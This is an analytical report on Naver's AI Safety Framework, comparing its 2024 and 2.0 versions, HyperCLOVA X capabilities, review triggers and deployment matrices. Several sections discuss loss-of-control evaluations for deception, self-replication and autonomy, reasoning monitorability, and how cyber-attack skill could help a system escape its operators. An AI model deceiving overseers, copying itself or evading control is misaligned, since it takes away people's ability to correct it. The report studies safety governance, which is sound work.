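# How Naver decides on AI risk under its AI Safety Framework

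## Naver, HyperCLOVA X and the two versions of the framework

Naver, founded in 1999, is South Korea's largest internet company. It runs the country's leading search engine and has businesses in shopping, payments, cloud computing and robotics. Naver reported sales of 12.04 trillion won (about 8.2 billion US dollars) for 2025. It also develops its own large language models, called HyperCLOVA X. In June 2024 it published an AI Safety Framework (ASF), which sets out how staff should assess the dangers of AI systems and which bodies in the company decide what to do about them. A second version, ASF 2.0, came out in July 2026. Naver now calls the first version "ASF Beta", referred to here as ASF 2024.

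### Who builds the models and who writes the rules

HyperCLOVA X now includes many models. Besides the general-purpose ones, there is SEED, a line of small models that anyone may download. When Naver announced the reasoning model THINK in June 2025, it reported that SEED had passed 500,000 downloads within a month of its April launch. "Omnimodal" versions, which handle images and sound as well as text, followed in December 2025, according to Naver's list of announcements. A version tuned for search runs inside AI Tab, the AI search service that Naver fully launched in June 2026.

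Naver Cloud, a subsidiary, builds the models. 이 (2026) described how the group splits the work in *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?*, an article for ZDNet Korea. Naver Cloud improves the general-purpose models, makes versions for defence, security and manufacturing, and sells them to businesses. An AI Lab at Naver's head office does longer-term research on subjects such as world models, which predict how a physical scene will change when a robot or a car acts in it. The lab is part of the Future AI Center, which ASF 2024 puts at the first stage of risk assessment.

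Naver Corporation, the parent company, announced the framework under its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, in a release of 17 June 2024. Neither version names Naver Cloud, though ASF 2.0 refers to "Team NAVER", a label for the whole group. The omission may not matter much in practice, because a parent company can normally tell a subsidiary what to do. But neither version explains how a decision by Naver's board would reach the people training HyperCLOVA X.

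### Where HyperCLOVA X stands in late 2026

HyperCLOVA X is well behind the leading models on public scores. These scores come mostly from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company that averages a set of benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. In December 2025, it first scored SEED Think, a HyperCLOVA X model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), at 44 points. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark* reported that this was the second-highest score in Korea. Artificial Analysis then replaced some of the easier tests with harder ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the new index with 51 points, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, while Dataconomy's *HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (32B)* lists the Naver model at 23.7 as of March 2026. Its score almost certainly fell from 44 because the tests changed.

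Other Korean developers have since moved ahead. In August 2026 Edaily reported index scores of 47 for Motif Technologies, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG's AI research institute. *개방형 국산 AI 출격…국가대표 4사4색 전략은* (이, 2026) lists the same four developers, and not Naver, as members of the science ministry's project to build national foundation models. The index had changed version again by August, so a point-by-point comparison with 23.7 would be unfair, and a 32-billion-parameter model is too small to show the most Naver can do.

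In June 2026, Naver Cloud was developing a larger HyperCLOVA X, with 500 billion parameters, to compete with the cheap and efficient Chinese models that many developers prefer, according to 현 (2026), in *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다*, a report for the Electronic Times. On the day of that report, six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese and none was Korean. At the end of October, a Naver official said that work to increase the parameter count was still in progress. In November, 권 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"…네모트론 협력 확대* that Naver Cloud was developing HyperCLOVA X by combining training techniques from Nvidia's open Nemotron models with its own Korean data.

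The ranking matters because, under ASF 2024, Naver regularly checks only "frontier AI" for loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human influence altogether. ASF 2024 defines frontier AI as systems with the highest capabilities that exist now or will within a few years. If that means the best in the world, it is not obvious that any current HyperCLOVA X model qualifies.

### What Naver promised in Seoul

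A frontier safety framework is a company's written policy for the severe risks of its most capable AI systems, such as help with making weapons or the loss of human control. It normally covers which risks the company will test for, which results would require stronger safeguards or a halt, and who decides. Companies write it early to settle these questions before they have a finished product and a launch date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that without thresholds fixed in advance, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc.

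Naver's framework originated in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary promises by AI companies that the UK government published on 21 May 2024, during the summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists Naver among the signatories, with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Samsung and others.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, reproduces the main clauses. Signatories agree to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the lifecycle, including before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They agree to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how their safeguards will keep risk within those limits. If no safeguard can do that, they promise not to develop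 or deploy the system at all. They also promise to assign internal roles and responsibilities for meeting these commitments, with enough resources to do so.

A threshold in this sense marks a level of danger, and under the Seoul text it should identify which results would be intolerable. ASF 2024 does contain a number, a sixfold rise in performance, which Naver suggests estimating from the computing power used in training. But that number only determines when staff run an extra assessment, not which results would be intolerable.

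The promise about development is also broader than a promise about release. A company that released no unsafe models would still break the development promise if it kept training a model whose risks it could not contain.

### From ethics principles to ASF 2.0

Naver had rules for AI before the Seoul summit. Its 2021 AI Ethics Principles, which are still on its website, commit the company to human-centred AI, avoiding unjust discrimination, giving users reasonable explanations, safety and privacy. In 2022 it added CHEC (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethical Considerations), an internal process in which staff check planned AI services against those principles. The principles and CHEC deal with the ordinary harms of consumer products, not with the risk that a model might help someone build a weapon.

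Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, announced in May 2024 that a more concrete safety framework would follow the next month, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*. Naver released ASF 2024 on 17 June. It covers two kinds of risk: loss of control, and misuse of AI systems for harmful ends such as making biochemical weapons.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. In March, Naver set up the AI Safety Center, a dedicated unit under its Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer (CRO). ASF 2.0 is dated 7 July. Naver presented it at the Seoul Forum on AI Safety and then announced it on 8 July.

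Naver (2026) gives three reasons for the new version. One is On-Service AI, its strategy of building AI into the services people already use. Examples include AI Tab, the AI Briefing summaries and a shopping agent. Naver argues, correctly, that the same model can carry different risks in different settings, so a review of the model alone will miss some of them. A false statement about a film's release date is a nuisance, but the same kind of error in a medical setting could injure someone.

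Naver also points out that its services now combine several models, whereas in 2024 a generative AI service typically sent every request to one large language model. A service may use both large and small models, some from outside Naver, and faults can arise from the way they are combined. This weakens any framework built around HyperCLOVA X alone, because some of the output users see may come from a model that Naver did not train.

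The remaining reason is the AI Basic Act, which has a category of "high-impact AI". Naver uses this category to define the "special domain" in ASF 2.0, the group of services subject to the new framework's strictest requirements.

Song Dae-seop, who leads AI safety policy at Naver, gave the same reasons at the launch. *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개* (박, 2026) reported that Song said the problem had grown from making one model safe to running services that combine many models for tens of millions of people. The company's plans support this. In November, Edaily's *네이버, 개인형 AI 에이전트 앱 연내 출시* (2026) reported that Naver would release a personal agent app before the end of the year. The app would make bookings and purchases for its user on Naver's own websites and on outside ones.

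These are good reasons to add a review of services, but they don't justify dropping the review of models, and they don't address loss of control. Naver writes in ASF 2.0 that it has built on the misuse risks in the 2024 text, but it doesn't mention the other half of that text, which covers loss of control. The closest it comes is a passage near the end about agents that reason and act on their own within limits set by the user, where Naver commits to examining risks that may need a new definition.

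### Whether the 2024 text still applies

Naver has kept ASF 2024 on its website. The cover of the English copy (Naver, 2024) gives 17 June 2024 as the date of first publication and names the AI Safety Center as the document's manager. That unit did not exist until March 2026, so someone at Naver must have edited the file since then.

The edit does not seem to have changed the rules. An English version that Naver (2024) posted on its HyperCLOVA X blog on 7 August 2024 has the same definitions of the two risks, the same assessment every three months or after a sixfold performance increase, the same table for deployment decisions and the same chain of bodies up to the board. It lacks the line about the manager and a closing part called "Looking Ahead", in which Naver says it will develop AI with other countries to suit their languages and cultures, integrate the framework into CHEC, make its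 safety governance more concrete, and take part in international work on AI safety.

"Looking Ahead" is probably not a late addition either. The June 2024 press release already describes the same joint development, including plans to identify risks particular to each culture and improve the benchmarks that measure them. Naver had most likely written the passage by August and left it out of the blog post.

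A more important difference is that Naver lists the bodies in the chain as its existing governance in the English version, but introduces them in the Korean copy (Naver, 2024) by saying that it is putting a management structure in place. That wording, together with the promise to make the structure more concrete, suggests that the chain was at least partly a plan in June 2024.

Naver does not say clearly whether ASF 2.0 replaces the 2024 text or supplements it. It writes of refining the framework since 2024 and of having "advanced the existing AI Safety governance structure", and 박 likewise described the new version as an update. ASF 2.0 does not withdraw the 2024 text or state that any of it remains in force. The company's AI safety page presents only ASF 2.0 and offers only that version for download. However, Naver has given the 2024 text a current manager, which suggests that the company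 still considers it relevant.

The question hardly matters for misuse and governance, because ASF 2.0 has its own misuse table and governance chain, and staff could not sensibly follow both versions. But ASF 2.0 has no replacement for the quarterly loss-of-control assessment. Either that assessment has lapsed or it is still based on a document that Naver keeps online but no longer promotes, so outsiders can't safely assume it continues.

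Staff assess risks first. Under ASF 2024, the Future AI Center brought departments together to discuss risks, while under ASF 2.0 the teams that run each service apply the framework with guidance from the AI Safety Center. The risk management working group is above them. In ASF 2024 it chooses which issues go to the board, and ASF 2.0 lists it under the CRO, in the same layer as the AI Safety Center. The board, or its Risk Management Committee, makes the final decision.

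## How the framework tests for loss of control

ASF 2024 deals with loss of control through what Naver calls the risk assessment scale. The scale sorts AI systems into three classes by technical level and sets review dates for one of them.

### Which systems get a review

The framework's classes are hyperscale AI, frontier AI and future AI. Naver does not define hyperscale AI. The English copy lists the evaluation cycle for hyperscale AI as "non-existent", and the schedule in the Korean original omits hyperscale AI. Naver reviews frontier AI every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Future AI means systems that nobody has built yet, and Naver will set a schedule for them once it knows what they can do.

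HyperCLOVA X fits two of these classes. *NAVER's approach to AI safety* (Naver, 2024), a blog post from August 2024, calls it both a "frontier AI model" and the world's third hyperscale generative model. Only the first label would require a review, which would take place every quarter. The post is partly marketing, but Naver published it two months after defining the first term, so the quarterly rule probably applied to HyperCLOVA X then.

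It is less clear that the rule applies now. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (Naver Cloud HyperCLOVA X Team, 2026) compares Naver's new model with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the much larger Qwen3 235B, and uses the word "frontier" for those two. On that usage, Naver's review schedule can stop applying to its own models if they fall behind the leading ones.

### What counts as loss of control

Naver defines loss of control as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and excludes the automation that exists today. In a sentence that appears only in the Korean original, Naver adds that this risk does not keep growing as performance improves, although some people think it could appear once systems become advanced enough. This view is defensible, because a system could be harmless for several generations and then stop being harmless. But it fits badly with a trigger that counts multiples of capability,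 because it implies that the risk depends on whether a system has passed a particular level, and Naver doesn't name one.

The August 2024 post describes another way the same outcome could happen. Naver worries that people may give AI too much power or leave decisions to it altogether, and that open-source release makes powerful models hard to monitor. Tests on a model would not detect people handing over too many decisions, so Naver would have to study how people use its services.

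### What has to rise sixfold

The English version refers to a sixfold increase in "performance", but the Korean word, used in both the text and the table, is 능력, which means ability or capability. Asia Business Daily's report on the launch, *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI*, also describes a more than sixfold increase in capability. Naver offers computing power only as an optional measure, reasoning that capability usually grows with model size. In the Korean text, the review triggered by a sixfold increase is in addition to the quarterly reviews, whereas the English could mean that the next quarterly review happens early.

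Neither text specifies the starting point for the comparison. The Korean says only "than before", which could mean since the last review or since the previous model. If the comparison restarts with each model, two fourfold jumps in a row would make a system sixteen times more capable without meeting the trigger.

Capability also has no natural unit. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* solved 21.8% of the tasks in Terminal Bench 1.0, which tests how well a model works through command-line jobs on a computer. Six times that is 131%, so no score on this test could reach the trigger. On a harder set of 47 tasks, the model scored 9.9%, and a sixfold rise would bring it to 59%. Small changes in the set-up also affect scores. In a test of customer-service agents for a telecoms company, the model's score rose from 65.1% to 92.3% when the team used a different AI model to play the customer.

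Given these problems, it makes sense that Naver suggested computing power instead.

### A worked example

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × parameters × training tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments a model reads. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training process corrects it.) *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* gives both figures for the first stage of training, 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens:

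6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations

This figure is a minimum because it leaves out the three later stages, for which the team does not state token counts. If it is used as the baseline, the trigger would fire at about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Naver could reach that by training a model of the same size on 36 trillion tokens, or a 192-billion-parameter model on the same 6 trillion.

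The 500-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA X that 현 reported in June 2026 may not pass that mark, despite its size. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those parameters. Naver has not published the number of training tokens, so the figures for the larger model below are illustrative.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Multiple of baseline |
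|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think, first stage | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.15 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| 500 billion parameters, all in use | 500 billion | 6 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 15.6 |
| 500 billion parameters, 40 billion in use | 40 billion | 6 trillion | 1.44 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 |
| The same, with more training data | 40 billion | 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.25 |

So the same headline size could mean an extra review or no extra review, depending on design choices that Naver has not made public.

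### When the early trigger matters

If Naver's training compute grew steadily by 4.5 times a year, it would grow about 1.46 times in a quarter and sixfold in a little over 14 months (ln 6 ÷ ln 4.5 ≈ 1.19 years). By then staff should have held four quarterly reviews. Compute growing at a steady rate would have to rise almost 1,300 times in a year to reach sixfold within one quarter.

The sixfold trigger therefore matters only when there is a sudden jump from one model to the next, as there might be with the 500-billion-parameter model. Even then, it can bring a review forward by three months at most. The quarterly schedule prompts nearly all reviews, and if it ended, only a sixfold rise could prompt one.

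Neither rule depends on release dates, so Naver could finish a model just after one review and release it well before the next. This may be tolerable for a chatbot on Naver's own servers, since Naver can withdraw it. But *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters. Naver cannot take those copies back, so a review after release would come too late to do much good.

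### Why compute is a weak proxy

Naver Cloud's research gives good reason not to rely on training compute. In *HyperCLOVA X THINK*, the HyperCLOVA X Team (2025) tested an image-reading version of its June 2025 reasoning model on 206 science and mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. The model got 46.4% right with its reasoning mode on and 21.7% with it off, when it answered without working through the problem first. Training compute was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the extra computing the model did while answering, which Naver's measure leaves out.

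Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, is another problem. The team combined it with pruning, the removal of less important parameters, to make the half-billion-parameter SEED 0.5B. This model cost about 39 times less to train than Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rival of similar size, and beat competing models on most benchmarks. It benefits from the computing that went into the larger model, but a count of its own training compute would not include that.

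Better methods have a similar effect. In one experiment, the team made a 3-billion-parameter model shallower and wider. The new design needed 13.7% less computing for a long passage of text and processed 15% more training data in the same time, with no loss of quality. The team also filtered its data heavily, keeping under 10% of documents in the first pass. None of these gains is close to sixfold alone, but they add up, and each makes a new model better than one would expect from its compute.

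The largest gap in this measure probably concerns agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. Between the two reports, Naver Cloud gave its models much more training as agents. It trained *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, first on general tasks and then on software engineering. A typical attempt at a software task took 40 turns and 37,000 tokens. The resulting model beat two open models of about its size on every agent test in the report.

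The compute trigger would not have fired for the 2026 model unless its later training stages were far larger than the first. The team withheld the 2025 model's parameter count, but compared the model with others of 14 to 32 billion parameters that it described as similar in size. The 2025 model trained on 7 trillion tokens in its first two stages. On those figures, the 2026 model used between 0.9 and 2 times as much compute in its first stage. Yet the 2026 model was much more of an agent than the 2025 model, and the ability to act without supervision should matter most in a loss-of-control review.

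Compute is useful because staff can calculate it before training ends and the figure is hard to dispute. It would be reasonable as one warning sign among several, and Naver writes only that staff "can" use it. But ASF 2024 does not suggest any other measure.

### What a review would involve

Developers that test for loss of control usually look for specific abilities, which may include autonomy (whether a model can carry out long tasks without help), deception (whether it misleads its operators to achieve a goal) and self-replication. To test self-replication, an evaluator could put an agent on an isolated network and see whether it can copy its own files to another machine and start running there. The developer would decide in advance what success rate is too high and what to do if a model reaches it.

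Naver's risk assessment scale includes no test for loss of control, no list of dangerous capabilities, and no threshold for a bad result. It also has no rule for what staff should do if a review finds that a model could evade human control. ASF 2024 does have rules for withholding a system, but they are in the part on misuse.

Naver had some excuse for this in June 2024, because tests for deception and self-replication were immature and a list of them would have dated quickly. It may also have had internal instructions that it didn't publish. But it could still have committed to a principle, such as not releasing a model that fails, and chosen the tests later. Either a full technical evaluation or a half-hour meeting would satisfy the quarterly rule as written.

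### Whether the reviews took place

Naver would have held about eight quarterly reviews between June 2024 and the publication of ASF 2.0 in July 2026 if it kept to its schedule. A Korean-language web search for the framework's terms for loss of control, the three-month cycle and the sixfold rule found the framework and news of its launch, but no review results. The search did not cover Naver's annual and ESG reports or the AI Safety Progress Report that Naver mentions in ASF 2.0, any of which could contain results.

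The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), which came out two months before the framework, covers toxic language, social bias and attacks by red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave), but not loss of control. Human raters also scored the models for safety from 0 (harmful) to 7 (safe). The larger HyperCLOVA X model averaged 3.82, while the smaller one scored about 4.2, level with GPT-4.

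The two later reports came out while the quarterly rule was in place. Neither report's main text contains a test for deception, self-replication or dangerous autonomy. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* describes making the model safer through filtered data, red-teaming and training it to refuse some requests, and warns that the model may still produce toxic or biased text. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* has even less on safety, but mentions following Naver's ethics guidelines and training the model on human preferences, partly to make it less harmful.

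In August 2024 Naver wrote that it regularly red-teamed HyperCLOVA X in 14 areas. The five it named were hate speech, violence, biased information, factual errors and copyright infringement, which are all problems with what a model writes rather than what it does.

The agent benchmarks come closest to a relevant test. A model that fails almost four in five Terminal Bench tasks is unlikely to manage something as difficult as escaping its developer's control. Naver could have used this result to argue that the risk was low, but it has not published such an argument. The benchmarks also measure only whether a model completes the task it was given, not whether it would do something nobody asked for.

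When the team trained *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* on human preferences, it rewarded only the final answers and not the reasoning before them. This would help anyone who did want to test for deception, because the model has less incentive to write reasoning that merely looks good, so its reasoning may be a somewhat better guide to what it is doing. In the 2025 report, the team said it did this to let the model develop its reasoning freely, and did not mention monitoring.

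In two years, Naver has not published a result, named a test or mentioned a completed review, which is reason to doubt that the quarterly rule led to much testing. The reviews may still have happened, since Naver never promised to publish them and companies often keep such work private.

### Loss of control in ASF 2.0

Naver dropped loss of control from ASF 2.0, along with the three-month cycle and the sixfold trigger. It now sorts risks into nine categories by who or what could be harmed (users, other members of society, or the "AI service ecosystem") and what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value, or fair treatment). *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) describes the change as a move from a single standard centred on performance to one that includes context, use and impact.

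ASF 2.0 could still cover some of the old concern under other names. A disaster caused by an AI system would threaten the lives of members of society. ASF 2.0 also requires safety evaluations of whether a service "operates as intended", and an agent that exceeded its instructions would fail that test. The AI Safety Center's remit runs "from the model to the service", so it still includes models. But none of this requires staff to check regularly whether a model is becoming harder to control, even though Naver notes in its closing remarks on agents that it is already introducing them.

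There is a serious case for the change. HyperCLOVA X is well behind the leading models, so if loss of control becomes a real danger, it will probably appear first in another company's system. Naver is most likely to cause harm through services with tens of millions of users. An agent's danger also depends in large part on what it is allowed to do. A shopping agent that can spend money without asking is riskier than the same model answering questions, and a review of the service is the right place to notice this. Quarterly reviews with no test attached may also have wasted the safety staff's time.

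However, a model's risk depends on what it can do, even if its developer is behind other companies. A company that is a year or two behind will eventually reach the level that worried the leaders. Open-weight models are also difficult to oversee, because once someone has downloaded one, there may be no Naver service to review.

Naver Cloud is also moving into areas where control matters more than in shopping. In September 2026 ZDNet Korea reported that the government had chosen it to develop AI for cybersecurity. It will use HyperCLOVA X and LG's EXAONE to build models in the 700-billion-parameter class, with one line strengthened for attack and another for defence, and test them at critical national facilities and industrial sites. Skill at breaking into computers is one of the abilities a system would need to escape its operators. In June, *국방 AX 힘 싣는 네이버클라우드…"2030년 전군 AI 에이전트 확산* (한, 2026)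 reported that Naver Cloud had unveiled a small model for drones, tactical vehicles and unmanned systems, and aimed to spread AI agents throughout the South Korean military by 2030. ASF 2.0 applies to AI services that Naver "develops and uses", and Naver does not explain how the framework would work when an army or a ministry runs the system.

The case for the change supports a lighter check on models, perhaps a short set of agent tests before each major release, but not removing the check entirely, particularly at a company that is building models to attack computer systems.

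## The rules for deploying or withholding a system

ASF 2024 sets out Naver's deployment rules in the risk assessment matrix, a two-by-two table that covers misuse. Staff place a system in the table by deciding whether its purpose is general or special and whether its need for safety guardrails is low or high. Guardrails can be technical measures, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, or policies, such as a rule about who may open an account.

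In the Korean original, Naver defines misuse risk as independent of how technically advanced a system is. The matrix should therefore cover every HyperCLOVA X model, including any too weak to count as frontier AI and so exempt from the quarterly reviews.

### The four cells of the 2024 matrix

A special purpose is one in an area that society worries about. Naver's only example is "biochemical weaponization" in the English version and the development of biochemical substances in the Korean. The Korean makes more sense, because approved users can have some special-purpose systems under the matrix, and Naver presumably does not intend to supply anyone with a weapons tool. Naver also wrote "biochemical material development" in its June 2024 press release.

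Four invented systems illustrate the table. The first is a tool that summarises restaurant reviews. Anyone can use it, and a malicious user could do little more with it than produce a misleading summary. Its purpose is general and its need for guardrails is low, so Naver would deploy it and monitor it afterwards.

A harder case is a general assistant that testers have persuaded to explain how to make a nerve agent. Its purpose is still general, since nearly everyone will use it for homework and emails, but the need for guardrails is now high. Naver would withhold it until further measures had reduced the risk. Naver also wants staff to block special-purpose abilities in general-purpose systems, so they would probably train the assistant to refuse such questions, or filter its answers, then test it again.

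A tool for hospital doctors might use a patient's symptoms and blood results to suggest which poison the patient has swallowed and how to treat it. Its purpose counts as special because of its field, but the need for guardrails is arguably low because it does not explain how to make or spread a poison. Naver would therefore open it only to authorised users. The Korean text uses the phrase "users with special qualifications", which suggests checking for something like a medical licence rather than asking people to register.

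The last system designs new toxic molecules so that a defence laboratory can prepare antidotes. It has a special purpose and a high need for guardrails, because a list of new poisons could also help a poisoner. Checking credentials would help, but one dishonest or careless user could leak the results. Naver would not deploy this system at all.

The diagnosis tool and the molecule designer both serve experts in toxicology, so they differ only in their need for guardrails. Naver does not define a "high" need. In the English version, teams calculate the probability of risks over a system's whole lifecycle, while in the Korean they assess whether those risks could arise. Neither version says what probability counts as high or how to weigh an unlikely disaster against a likely nuisance. One reviewer might rate the diagnosis tool's need as low because it contains no recipes, and hospitals would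 get the tool. Another might rate it as high because the tool reveals which poisons doctors would fail to recognise, and then nobody would get it.

### How firm the refusal was

In the strictest outcome, staff should not deploy a system that has a special purpose and also requires guardrails. Naver writes that such cases may arise "in theory". The Korean version is clearer that the need for guardrails must be high. The phrase "in theory" suggests that Naver did not expect to use this rule, though it is sensible to write one for a case that has not come up yet.

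Naver stated a softer rule in its press release, which says it withholds systems needing extensive safety measures, "regardless of their intended use", until it has reduced their risks. Under that rule, Naver would delay the molecule designer, like the general assistant, instead of refusing it. The framework's own summary of how to manage risks also describes a delay for systems that need guardrails, with no exception for special purposes.

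Naver does not specify whether staff rate a system's need for guardrails before or after adding them. If they rate it afterwards, developers could add enough protection to the molecule designer to lower its rating and move it to the cell for authorised users, so the decision not to deploy it could be temporary. If they rate it beforehand, no added protection can change the rating, and the decision is permanent. Rating afterwards fits more of the text, since the general assistant can clearly leave its cell once the extra measures work.

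The matrix covers only misuse, so it has no rule for acting on a bad result from a loss-of-control review. Staff could improvise by using it to rate such a system as having a high need for guardrails, which would at least delay the system's release.

Open-weight models don't fit the matrix well either. Naver can limit a system to authorised users, or monitor its use, only while it controls access. The practical choice for an open-weight model is therefore whether to release it at all, but ASF 2024 has no separate rule for this.

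The safeguards that Naver lists alongside the matrix mostly address sensitive questions and social bias. Naver names three Korean datasets, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, which it has used with HyperCLOVA X. Both problems matter for a Korean chatbot, but a model could do well on all three datasets and still explain how to make a nerve agent.

### The risk taxonomy of 2026

ASF 2.0 has two tables. Staff use the first, the risk taxonomy, to identify what could go wrong with a service. They then use the second, the impact assessment matrix, to decide how much protection the service needs.

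Each of the taxonomy's nine cells contains only the names of a protected group, such as users, and a protected value, such as physical safety. Naver does not define one of the three groups, the "AI service ecosystem", which presumably includes the shops, publishers and other businesses that depend on its services. It is also unclear what belongs in some cells, such as the one for the life and physical safety of the ecosystem, because Naver explains physical safety as protecting the lives of users and the public.

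A misleading review summary could drive customers away from a restaurant, which is a loss of economic value in the ecosystem. The other three invented systems all threaten the lives of members of society, so they fall in the same cell. But the diagnosis tool is dangerous when it makes a mistake, so better accuracy would make it safer. Better accuracy would make the assistant and the molecule designer more dangerous, because the danger is that they give a correct answer to the wrong person.

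Staff would therefore need a more detailed list of risks than the nine cells, and Naver seems to have one. In September, Edaily's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) reported that the company had broken AI risks down into 110 items and checked 10,000 cases. ASF 2.0 does not include these items, nor does it mention biochemical weapons, the main example of misuse in the 2024 text.

### The impact assessment matrix of 2026

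In the impact assessment matrix, staff first decide whether a service belongs to a special or a general domain. They classify general-domain services as broad or narrow in scope of use, and they rate each service's impact on the protected groups and values as high or low. Naver gives four entries for the six possible combinations.

| Type of service | Naver's risk grade | What staff must do |
|---|---|---|
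| Special domain, high impact | High | Assess impact before launch and keep evaluating safety afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable | Establish suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, broad scope or high impact | Notable | Establish suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, narrow scope and low impact | Low | Establish safety measures, then respond to problems and improve the service after launch |

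Naver's table links the third entry to broad scope, whereas the explanation below it refers to high impact, so either is probably enough.

"Special" now has a legal meaning. Under the AI Basic Act, high-impact AI means AI systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights and that people use in one of the areas the Act lists. A translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), gives these areas:

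- energy and drinking water
- health care and medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations
- judgements with a major effect on a person's rights, such as hiring and lending decisions
- transport
- government decisions that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
- the assessment of schoolchildren

A presidential decree can add others.

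This is an improvement on 2024, when Naver decided for itself what was special and published one example. An outsider can now compare a service with a list in law. For doubtful cases, the amended Act has an article on confirming whether a system is high-impact AI, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's contents list (KLRI, 2026). The science ministry has also issued guidelines on this question, which the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee summarises in its *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025).

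Naver does not define high or low impact, and "broad scope" could refer to the number of purposes or the number of users. Naver mentions the risk of use "across diverse purposes", which suggests the number of purposes, but it also notes that a service's impact may change as its scope expands. The restaurant tool serves only one purpose, but millions of people might see its summaries if Naver put it on its main search page.

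The cell for special services with low impact is also puzzling, because the legal definition already requires a potential for significant impact. But Naver describes the special domain as the areas where high-impact AI is used, so it may intend this cell for minor services in those areas, such as hospital appointment reminders.

### The same four systems under both tables

| Invented system | Place in 2024 | Outcome in 2024 | Place in 2026 | Outcome in 2026 |
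|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant review summaries | General purpose, low need for guardrails | Deploy and monitor | General domain, narrow scope, low impact | Establish safety measures, then respond and improve after launch |
| General assistant that can explain nerve agents | General purpose, high need | Withhold until further measures reduce the risk | General domain, broad scope, high impact | Establish safety measures in advance |
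| Poison diagnosis for hospitals | Special purpose, low need | Open to authorised users only | Special domain, high impact | Assess impact before launch, keep evaluating afterwards |
| Designer of toxic molecules | Special purpose, high need | Do not deploy | General domain, narrow scope, high impact | Establish safety measures in advance |

The restaurant tool gets much the same treatment in both years. The general assistant probably does too, since Naver would have to put safety measures in place before launch. But in 2024 staff could deploy the assistant only once they judged that those measures had reduced the risk enough, whereas the 2026 entry requires only that suitable measures exist.

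The diagnosis tool rightly moves up to the strictest grade, because a wrong answer could kill a patient. The 2024 matrix did not cover that danger, since a doctor who trusts a wrong answer is not misusing the tool. Naver's requirement is also firmer than the law's, because Naver commits to an impact assessment before launch. According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a legal guide, companies that operate high-impact AI must have plans for risk management, user protection and human supervision, but need only "endeavour" to assess the impact on fundamental rights beforehand.

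However, no entry in the 2026 matrix limits a service to qualified users. Staff could still restrict the diagnosis tool this way as a safety measure, but they no longer have to.

The molecule designer, by contrast, moves down from a ban to the middle grade. Biochemical research is not on the Act's list, so the tool belongs to the general domain unless a decree adds it. One could argue that work on antidotes counts as health care, which would put the tool in the special domain. Naver would then have to assess its impact before launch and evaluate it afterwards, but the table still would not require Naver to withhold it. Naver's written rules are therefore now stricter for a hospital tool that might make a mistake than for a tool that designs poisons.

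The 2024 matrix already sorted systems by intended use, so the attention to use that Lee reported as a change is new only compared with the loss-of-control scale. The risk grades aren't new either, since the Korean version of that matrix already labelled its cells as low, present or high "AI service risk". Naver kept a high-risk grade but changed the consequences of that grade.

### Whether Naver can still refuse to deploy

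The 2026 matrix does not include withholding a service among its outcomes. Naver comes closest to such a rule in a separate passage on safety evaluation for harmful and inaccurate outputs, where it writes that it uses the results to determine whether a service "meets our safety standards". It does not say what the standards are or what happens if a service fails them.

One reading is that a service that fails the check cannot launch, since there would be little point in checking it against a standard if the result made no difference. The passage describes further evaluations "even after launch", so the first check must come before launch. Naver also makes the board the final decision-maker on AI safety, which implies that it has real decisions to make. Staff also seem to be applying the framework. 정 (2026) reported in *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* that Naver had published an AI Safety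 Progress Report with cases from actual services. If staff have checked 10,000 cases, they probably have some internal idea of what counts as a pass.

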